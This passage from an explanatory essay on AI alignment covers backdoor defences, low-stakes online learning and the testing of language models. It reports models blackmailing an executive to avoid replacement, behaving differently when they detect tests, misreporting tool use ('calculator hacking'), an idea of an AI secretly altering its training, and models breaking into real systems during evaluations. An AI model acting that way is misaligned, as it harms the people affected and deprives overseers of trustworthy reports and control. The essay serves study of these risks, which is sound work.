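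Melo and colleagues extend this idea to a judge that checks every output. The system gives an answer if the judge approves it and a harmless default otherwise. The judge only has to detect an attempt to empty a bank account, whatever prompted it, so it needs no information about RSA-2048. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues accept that defining one is the main difficulty. This brings back the problem of choosing an objective. For the sleeper agents, the judge would also need to be good at computer security, because the holes in their code could be subtle.

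Goldwasser and colleagues consider restricting the training process instead. If the bank specifies the training method and supplies the random numbers, the firm could prove that it followed the instructions. This would take considerably more resources than ordinary training, and it doesn't help a bank that hired the firm because the bank didn't know how to train a model.

### Judging each input as it arrives

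The owners of the RSA-2048 assistant can't search for its trigger, but they may not have to. Anyone who wants to make the assistant misbehave must send it the factors, which the owners can then see in the input. They could therefore protect themselves by inspecting only the inputs the system actually receives, as long as they can recognise the dangerous one before the assistant acts on it.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

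1. The attacker chooses how often each input occurs and picks a function that gives a yes-or-no answer to each.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, which must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the first on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

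Defence would be impossible without the random choice in step 2. If the attacker could choose the trigger, nothing would distinguish an altered function from an original one.

Even with a random trigger, the defender needs some restriction on which functions are allowed. Suppose the function is one of the lock's 256 tables, all eight inputs are equally common, and the attacker changes one entry in a randomly chosen table. The result is another of the 256 tables, with nothing to show which entry was changed, so the defender can only guess. Hubinger's class of all functions is therefore the worst case for this kind of defence.

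How much freedom a class of functions gives an attacker depends on its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every combination of answers. The lock's tables have a VC dimension of 8. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can be almost certain of winning when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the altered function differs on one input in a billion, the defender's chance of error is on the order of one in a million.

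Real defenders have limited computing power. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient method can learn from examples. But if certain cryptographic tools for hiding how a program works are secure, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small circuits.

Sometimes defence is much easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. If all inputs are equally likely, one in 2³⁰ reaches the end of a given branch 30 questions long. In a tree with 1,000 branches, all the branches at least that long together receive fewer than one input in a million. The defender can therefore reject any input that ends up on a very long branch, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it depends on how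 the function reaches its answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence at this stage that adds random noise to each input to disrupt any trigger that consists of a small change. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large the change is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive models, and they note its limits. In their game, the attacker must work with a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its architecture and training data. Defences that learn a clean copy of the function are also less convincing against deceptive models, because the worry is that a similar learning process made the model deceptive in the first place.

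Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences. If a monitor could recognise the computation by which a model classifies an input as coming from after training, it might catch the model on any input classified that way. But they have few examples of such defences, and a trained network may be hard to understand even if nobody tried to disguise it. However, a developer knows much more about its own model than the defender in the game does, since it has the training data and can study the whole training process. They note that in their proof about circuits, a defender who had the secret key used to build the altered function could easily detect the trigger.

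## An assistant that is corrected as it works

An online shop uses an AI assistant to decide whether to grant each refund request. The owner checks every decision soon afterwards and says whether it was right, and the assistant learns from her corrections. A wrong decision costs the shop about £20. The owner can't test the assistant in advance on everything a customer could write, but she may not need to, because each mistake is cheap and she can correct it before the assistant repeats it many times.

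Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes this kind of situation, which probably gives the strongest reason to consider only the inputs a system actually receives. He calls a situation low-stakes if a few wrong decisions would do little harm. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This definition excludes any AI system that could quickly corrupt its training or take control of resources from people.

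Developers can then train the system on the decisions that actually come up, without having to anticipate the tricky ones. If the shop starts selling furniture, the assistant may handle the new requests badly for a while, but retraining will correct it, and its mistakes in the meantime will do little harm in total. Christiano wanted a precise version of the problem of finding a good objective. He considers "inner" and "outer" alignment useful for intuition, but doesn't think they divide the problem cleanly enough for research.

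### At most ten mistakes

He draws on the mathematics of online learning. Machine learning usually separates training from testing, but in online learning the two alternate, as Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains in his 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019). The system answers each question as it arrives, then learns from the result. The questions can come from any source, even a hostile one, so nobody has to specify an input distribution.

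Suppose the shop's refund policy depends on ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether customers need a receipt and whether opened goods qualify. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, one of which is the owner's, and the assistant doesn't know which. Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, describes a method called the halving algorithm:

1. Keep a list of all the rules that agree with every correction so far.
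2. When a request arrives, see what each rule on the list recommends and follow the majority.
3. When the owner gives the right answer, cross off every rule that recommended the wrong one.

If 600 of the 1,024 rules recommend a refund and the owner says the assistant should have refused, 424 rules remain. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, because the assistant is wrong only when at least half of them are wrong. After M mistakes, at most 1,024 ÷ 2ᴹ rules are left. The owner's rule is never removed, so at least one rule is always left, and M can't exceed 10.

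The assistant therefore makes at most ten mistakes on any sequence of requests, however long, even if a malicious customer chooses the requests. Without the majority vote, an assistant that just followed any one rule still on the list might remove only one rule with each mistake, and so could make 1,023 mistakes.

Two rules that differ only about opened perfume will both stay on the list if nobody ever returns any. If they are the last two rules left and someone returns an opened bottle after ten years, the assistant makes at most one mistake about it. The electronic lock also had wrong entries for situations that never came up, but a correction after the fire would have come too late.

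Delayed corrections weaken the guarantee. If the owner updates the assistant only after every 100 requests, the assistant may repeat an error throughout a batch. At most ten batches can contain mistakes, but together they can contain up to 1,000.

An assistant that makes ten mistakes isn't optimal under Hubinger's definition, even if each mistake is corrected immediately, because the definition requires the best answer to every input the system receives. The low-stakes setting only requires the average loss to become small.

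### Wrong corrections and missing rules

The halving algorithm depends on the owner's corrections being right. If she once says "refuse" when her policy is to refund, the assistant crosses off the right rule and never restores it. Some corrections may also never arrive. Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a spam filter that gets feedback only on the emails that reach the inbox. Similarly, if the owner checks only the decisions that customers complain about, she will rarely hear about undeserved refunds.

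The owner's policy might also be missing from the list. Shalev-Shwartz shows how bad this can be using just two rules, "always refund" and "always refuse". An adversary waits for each answer and then declares the opposite to be correct. After 1,000 requests the assistant has made 1,000 mistakes, but one of the two rules has made at most 500.

Researchers therefore often measure *regret* instead of counting mistakes:

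> regret = the assistant's total loss − the total loss of the best single rule on the same requests.

If the assistant may choose its answers partly at random, and the adversary has to fix the right answer before seeing the assistant's choice, the assistant can keep its expected regret below √(½ × ln N × T) for N rules and T requests. With 1,024 rules, it can expect to make at most about 186 more mistakes than the best rule over 10,000 requests (1.9% of requests), and about 1,862 more over a million (0.19%).

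An assistant with low regret can still make many mistakes. If the best rule is wrong 30% of the time, the assistant may be too. The bound also counts an answer as right when it agrees with the feedback. A few mistaken corrections do limited damage, but if the owner consistently approves refunds for customers who write politely, an assistant with low regret will learn to approve them as well.

### When one mistake is too many

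Suppose each of the ten mistakes had a 10% chance of bankrupting the shop, instead of costing £20. The shop's chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The shop would probably go bankrupt, even though the mistake bound still holds.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual goal of making average regret approach zero assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get an overall chance, and require the system's overall chance to approach that of a mentor whom the system can ask what to do.

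They prove that, in the worst case, a system that doesn't keep asking for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. But they also give an algorithm whose extra risk and rate of asking both approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary online learning. For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated on particular cases. The algorithm asks about unfamiliar inputs, and it relies on the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. This is plausible for many refund requests, but the measure of similarity has to reflect important details, such as a changed digit in an account number that could send the money to a thief.

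### Customers who react

So far, the requests have not depended on the assistant's answers. Suppose they do, and the first request is for a free sample, so neither answer costs the shop anything in itself. If the assistant refused, all the later customers would be honest and cost the shop nothing. Instead it agrees, the news spreads, and the next 1,000 requests come from fraudsters who each cost the shop £20 whether the assistant pays or argues.

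| First answer | Loss on the requests that arrived | Loss on the requests it would have led to |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Refuse | £20,000 | £0 |

The assistant's regret is zero because no other rule would have done better with those fraudsters, even though a different first answer would have kept them away.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning here because it compares the system with an impossible rival, one that gives different answers while the world keeps reacting to the system's original ones. A system could lower its regret by choosing an action that makes every later option equally terrible, in which case it is only "learning how to make its competitors look bad". According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret has no natural interpretation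 when the adversary reacts.

Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead:

> policy regret = the system's total loss − the lowest total loss any rival would have had if it had acted from the start.

In the example this is £20,000. Calculating it requires knowing which customers would have written to an assistant that refused the first request, the same counterfactual that arose with forecasters. Online learning doesn't need an input distribution, but it still involves counterfactuals if the inputs depend on what the assistant does.

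*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example. One action leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"), and the agent has no information about which is which. Some earlier researchers judge an agent only on the states it reaches. By that standard, an agent in Hell does perfectly, since nothing it could do there would be better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path. They show that, with the mentor's help and under assumptions similar to those of the earlier paper, the agent's average regret and its rate of asking for help can both approach zero, even when some errors are permanent.

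Without help, no method can guarantee low policy regret in a world where an action can affect rewards forever. Arora and colleagues prove this by showing that, for any first action a system might take, there is a possible world where that action is penalized forever and the others are rewarded.

The problem becomes manageable if the world has a short memory. Suppose each loss depends only on the current action and the previous m. The system can then repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds and judge it by its average loss, because earlier actions affect only the first m rounds of the batch. If R(J) is the bound on ordinary regret over J rounds, policy regret against the best single action is at most

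> τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For example, if R(J) = √J, m = 2 and τ = 100, the bound over a million rounds is 10,000 + 20,000 + 100 = 30,100, or about 0.03 per round when each loss is between 0 and 1.

### What Christiano's bound counts

Christiano avoids the free-sample problem by including later consequences in the value of each answer. He defines U[t](y) as the expected utility if the system gives answer y at step t and is aligned at every later step. Agreeing to the first request therefore costs £20,000 straight away, because even an aligned assistant would then have to deal with the fraudsters.

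With this definition, the system's total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls at each step. Suppose an aligned assistant would earn the shop £1,000. The real assistant's first answer reduces this to £990, its second changes nothing, and its third reduces it to £985. The shortfalls are then £10, £0 and £5, which add up to the £15 the shop has lost.

Let ρ be the most that a single answer can change this utility, and k the delay before the system can learn from it. Christiano's goal is a total utility within some constant multiple of

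> ρ × k × √T

of what an aligned model would achieve over T decisions. If ρ is £20, k is 1 and the constant is 1, the shortfall over 10,000 requests is at most £2,000, or 20p a request. If k is 100, it is £200,000, the same as losing £20 on every request. The guarantee becomes useful again only after many more requests.

The free sample shows that an answer can have high stakes even if it costs nothing at the time. Here ρ is at least £20,000, so the bound is useless. If customers remembered only the last two answers, an answer could affect only the next two requests, and ρ would be small. Low stakes and short memory therefore help in much the same way, by limiting the damage a mistake can do later.

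The standard proof requires a convex loss, which is roughly bowl-shaped, so following the slope downhill leads to the lowest point. Neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano expects a similar guarantee to hold in practice if the aligned model is easy enough to find, and notes that training failures would hurt aligned and unaligned models alike. He suggests comparing the system with the best model that training can find. A commenter replied that the real alternative might be human staff, who could do better than any such model.

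The larger problem is that nobody can calculate U. Whether a decision was right may depend on facts that nobody learns for years, so the objective has to rely on what people can reasonably expect. Christiano thinks low stakes won't prevent disaster if people can't understand what the systems are doing, because things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces". Another commenter observed that the training signal has to generalise far, even though the system no longer does. For example, when the shop starts selling medicines, the assistant can wait for the owner to correct it, but the owner must already know the right answers.

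### How quickly goals change

The effect of correction also depends on what the system learns from it. In Framing 3 of *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo considers advanced systems that continue to receive training updates while people use them. Their goals may change easily, so that a few penalties stop any misbehaviour, or they may keep their goals and learn only that people tend to catch a particular kind of misbehaviour. Ngo compares them with humans, who learn quickly from few examples but may keep the desire to survive despite a great deal of punishment.

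Ngo calls a bad outcome an *online outer alignment failure* if better feedback during deployment could easily have prevented it. If the system's goals were too resistant for that feedback to change, his classification depends on why. It was an outer failure earlier in training if better rewards could have changed the goals then, and an inner failure if a strong inductive bias made them hard to change at any point.

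Ngo sees no need for an exact boundary on how many updates are too many. He mentions 10, 1,000 and 100,000, and suggests that Christiano's idea of stakes could supply a boundary. If the shop updates its assistant after every 100 requests, 10 updates take 1,000 requests and 100,000 updates take 10 million. Correcting the assistant within 1,000 requests may be quick enough to prevent serious losses, but taking 10 million almost certainly isn't. On this account, the same resistance to feedback could be tolerable in one shop and disastrous in another, so the classification depends on the surrounding safeguards as well as on the system. A commenter added that a sufficiently capable AI might secretly alter its own training so that the updates had no effect.

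Shah has a simpler way to apply the old distinction between training and deployment to a system that never stops learning. He chooses a moment and treats everything before it as training and everything after it as deployment. If a system causes a catastrophe, he would choose the moment when it begins to carry out its plan. As with the code-writing system, the failure is outer if the feedback before that moment was bad, and inner otherwise.

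This gives a definite answer, but only in hindsight, since the owner can't know in advance which moment will matter. Shah also accepts that the labels can be misleading. He would call the failure one of generalisation even if every input after the chosen moment were identical to one the system had already handled well, though he doesn't expect such a case.

### Are the stakes ever low?

Shah doesn't think low-stakes alignment can be used to classify real failures, because stakes are a property of the environment and the real environment is always high-stakes. This is a good objection to defining outer alignment as low-stakes alignment, but a weaker one to Christiano's own proposal, which was to solve an easier problem first and deal with catastrophes separately. Shah also saw an advantage in making the low-stakes assumption about the environment, since researchers can't then make their task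 too easy by assuming a convenient kind of AI system.

Developers can also try to limit the harm that mistakes can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI system is safe to use for its own AI research. One copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back a report. Staff then reset the data centre. Throughout deployment, two AI debaters argue over whether each answer or action is right, and the system keeps training on the results.

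If this works, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share ε of cases. But it might coordinate its mistakes. If ε is one in 1,000 and a run involves 50,000 actions, about 50 of them could be wrong, so the developers must show that even the worst combination of 50 undetected actions couldn't cause serious harm. This is stricter than requiring a low average loss per action. The developers reset the data centre to limit how many actions the system can coordinate. The final report gets extra checks, and people use it only if it passes every one.

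Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. Developers would need evidence that the system isn't avoiding successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They would also need human judgements without large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts, even though they exclude questions that involve value judgements. One reviewer of Christiano's post, however, thinks existing techniques have already mostly solved the low-stakes problem. The reviewer cites no particular experiment, and the gaps Buhl and colleagues identify make this claim hard to accept for systems whose work people struggle to judge.

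## Testing language models on invented and on recorded inputs

The shop owner could wait for customers to expose her assistant's mistakes because each mistake cost only about £20. A company about to release a language model to millions of people usually wants to find the worst mistakes first. It can test the model on invented situations, or it can take conversations people had with an older model and see how the new one would reply. This choice resembles the one between the all-inputs and received-inputs definitions, because invented situations can include anything the model *could* receive, while past conversations are the best guide to what it *will* receive.

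These tests evaluate trained models, but outer alignment is a property of objectives. To find out whether the objective caused a bad answer, someone has to score that answer with the objective and check whether a better one would have scored higher. A good result doesn't establish outer alignment either, because the company has tested only one model, which is almost certainly not optimal. The tests are still useful because they show how much anyone can learn about a model's behaviour on each set of inputs.

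### Blackmail at a company that doesn't exist

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is probably the best-known test on invented inputs. As TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) explains, the researchers gave models control of an email account in a simulated company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Willison's blog post about the study, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models. The study covered 16 models, and DeepSeek-R1, for example, resorted to blackmail in 79% of runs.

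In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether its situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

The model sorted these runs itself, so we can't be sure that its belief caused the difference. Something else about a run might have made the model more likely both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail. But if the belief did matter, the overall rate is hard to interpret. A model that believed half its runs were real would choose blackmail in about 31% of all runs. If it got better at spotting tests and believed only a tenth were real, the rate would fall to about 11%, even though its blackmail rate in the runs it believed were real hadn't changed.

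Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise this kind of research more broadly, comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. They think the blackmail scenario has a similar fault because its designers strongly pressured the model and closed off other ways for it to reach its goal. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

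They also doubt that such behaviour always deserves the sinister descriptions researchers give it. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert, then lets it learn that another is better. Nobody worries if the model wavers between the two. Many experiments on "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals that people don't want) have the same structure, a conflict between two instructions, but with a more alarming story.

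Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their scenario was artificial and left the model few options, and said they knew of no case of such behaviour in real use. They defended the test by arguing that developers should look for dangerous behaviour before giving models more independence and access to sensitive information, instead of waiting for it to hurt someone.

Both sides have a point, partly because they are answering different questions. If every possible input counts, one clear failure shows that a model isn't optimal on an objective that penalises blackmail, however contrived the input. If only received inputs count, we also need to know whether the model will ever receive a similar input, which the experiment can't show. The dessert example is a problem under either definition, because we can't call an answer a failure without knowing the right answer to a pair of conflicting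 instructions.

### When a model recognises the test

Researchers call a model *evaluation-aware* if it recognises that someone is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported on an experimental training run. The rate at which models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning rose from 2% in an early version to 20.6% in a later one. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early method for reducing scheming, but the results are hard to interpret if models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising more of the tests.

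Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. The rate at which models mention being tested has not risen steadily. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but the newer model may have recognised just as many tests and mentioned fewer of them.

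Summerfield and colleagues object to the claim that models "know" when someone is testing them. One study had shown that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, but a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't thereby know whether its own computer is indoors. The objection to that study is fair. However, a model that changes its behaviour in response to signs of a test can mislead developers whether or not it knows anything.

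Invented inputs can be an easier test than recorded ones, even though the all-inputs definition is stricter than the received-inputs definition. Researchers can test only a few of the possible inputs, and the ones they invent often look artificial. A model that behaves well whenever it detects this could pass all those tests and still misbehave with ordinary users. Like the sleeper agents, it would misbehave in response to a trigger, in this case the absence of a test.

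### Replaying old conversations

In December 2025, OpenAI described tests it called *production evaluations*, which use real conversations to make the model less likely to recognise a test. The company took conversations from GPT-5 and had a newer model write the last reply again. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a fuller version of the method:

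1. Choose messages at random from people's recent conversations with an older model, and remove everything that came after each message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds, and use each rate as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. Once the model is in use, count again and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, with information that could identify users removed. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged 5.4% of GPT-5.2's real conversations and 5.1% of its replayed ones to be tests, compared with 99–100% of runs from ordinary tests. This measure is open to the objection about photographs, but the model's own reasoning showed a similar pattern. The model mentioned alignment tests in its reasoning in 26.8% of runs designed to detect scheming, and in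 fewer than 0.02% of both real and replayed conversations.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times between releases, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while an older test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, their forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous release.

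Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The same behaviour is also the best evidence for the method. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that replaying GPT-5's conversations would have revealed it before release. In the December post, OpenAI blamed a training bug that had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. In this case, then, a failure on recorded inputs revealed a problem with the rewards. As with the merge button, whether the objective was at fault depends on whether "objective" means the rule the developers intended or the rewards the system received.

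### What old conversations leave out

Hubinger's definition seems very hard to apply in advance because nobody knows all the inputs a model will receive. A random sample of those inputs would be enough to estimate how often the model misbehaves on them, but the available sample comes from the past. It can't contain questions about events that haven't happened yet or requests that depend on unreleased tools. People may also give a more capable model tasks they wouldn't have given its predecessor.

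Old conversations have the further problem that their users were reacting to another model's replies. A record of one model's inputs doesn't show what another would have received, as we saw with forecasters. Williams and colleagues measured the effect after GPT-5.4's release by having it answer messages from GPT-5.2's conversations and from its own, so that only the source of the messages differed. If the replay had otherwise matched real use, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, which better engineering might remove.

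This is encouraging for ordinary chat when one model replaces another. It is weaker evidence about sudden changes. The main study left out business accounts, attached files and OpenAI's programming tool. The method replays only one reply at a time, so it doesn't show where a whole conversation with the new model would lead.

The researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that the forecasts were worst where current use had changed most from the old conversations, especially for technical tasks and tasks where models use tools. An outside auditor can therefore learn something from WildChat, but less about the newest uses of AI.

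### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a perfectly representative sample may be too small. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure each time someone uses it. The chance that 10,000 tests include at least one failure is

> 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

If a model fails about once in every million uses, we should expect about 100 failures in 100 million uses. The developer would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure before release.

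Passing every test also doesn't rule out rare failures. If 10,000 random tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would lead to 30,000 failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its own method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. For a particular harmful text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to words, without waiting for the model to produce it.

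They then look at how this probability grows as they consider rarer and riskier questions. If p is the probability for the riskiest question in a group of n, they assume that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend it. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions and finds that −ln p halves with each tenfold increase:

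| Size of group (n) | −ln p | Chance that its riskiest question produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

The developer may never have seen a harmful reply, but can forecast that the worst of 100,000 questions will produce one fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. An underestimate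 could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

They also forecast how models given different instructions about their role would answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, a model's choice between two written options may not show what it would do when free to act.

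In these experiments, the researchers extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Another model wrote the questions, and the researchers assumed that those in the test and those in later use came from the same distribution. So the method helps developers account for the number of inputs a system will receive, but they still have to know what kinds to expect.

Developers can instead search for inputs that cause failures. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find inputs too rare to come up in practice and miss others that people will actually send. The rare inputs still count against the model under the all-inputs definition. A developer who uses the received-inputs definition has less reason to worry about them, but still needs to find any inputs people will send that the search missed.

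### Inputs that are dangerous to test

More tests won't help if the test itself could cause a disaster. For this reason, Carlsmith distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* defines dangerous inputs as those "that make options for rogue behavior available". He is mainly concerned about a system that could use such an option to escape human control. A developer can't find out whether it would do so by giving it a real chance, because if it escaped, the developer might not get a second attempt.

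The system therefore has to learn from safe inputs how to behave on dangerous ones. Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless. He is confident, for example, that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity. He also says that a system needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, which fits his earlier view that practical alignment is what ultimately matters.

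Carlsmith plans first to make the system follow instructions on safe inputs and to prevent it from merely pretending to. Researchers could then study whether its good behaviour will carry over to dangerous inputs, and make sure their instructions rule out rogue behaviour. They can test an AI system on a huge range of safe inputs, quickly and under controlled conditions, which gives them an advantage over psychologists.

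But some useful inputs are unavailable even if they are safe. Carlsmith mentions a world where someone has cured cancer or factored RSA-2048, the number whose factors served as a trigger earlier. Fewer inputs are also safe as systems become more capable. Even an ordinary conversation might be dangerous with a system that is extremely good at manipulating people.

Williams and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they replayed the work of programming assistants. The older model had edited files and sent requests over the internet. An unreleased model doing the same on live systems might cause the harm they were trying to predict, so they had another language model, the simulator, invent the results of its actions. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When they gave the simulator the original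 conversation, the code and other records, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### When the test was real

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that the opposite had happened in some of its tests, the earliest in April. Models had attacked real systems in what their developers thought was a simulation. OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations.

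In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into another computer. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and the model had no internet access. The computers were in fact connected to the internet, because Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests had misunderstood each other.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
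| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Realised that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
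| An unreleased research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 took unfamiliar security certificates and the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were fake. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it thought it was in a test, but the same belief made it easier for Mythos 5 to justify an attack. Developers therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

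Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models were doing their assigned task with false information about their surroundings. That classification seems reasonable for the research model, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed. Only the newest model stopped, but six runs on different tasks aren't enough to show that newer models behave better.

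Carlsmith's distinction depends on what a system can actually do, so a developer can mistake a dangerous input for a safe one. Breaking into a target is harmless if the computer is sealed, but may be a crime if it is connected. The model receives the same text at the start of both runs, though it can look for more evidence of whether the computer is connected before it acts.

The incidents also make it harder to separate invented inputs from received ones. Hubinger's footnote covers every data point that a model "ever encounters", which, read literally, includes tests, so an invented situation becomes a received input as soon as someone runs it. The malicious package reached 15 real systems when nobody had yet decided to use the model for anything except a test, so counting tests as received inputs is more than a technicality, though it may seem like one when the company and its executive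 are fictional.

If developers trained a model on exercises like these and rewarded it only for finding the hidden text, it would get no reward for stopping when the target turned out to be real. A more realistic simulation wouldn't fix that. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems they could attack. A training objective would need a similar limit, with a penalty for crossing it.
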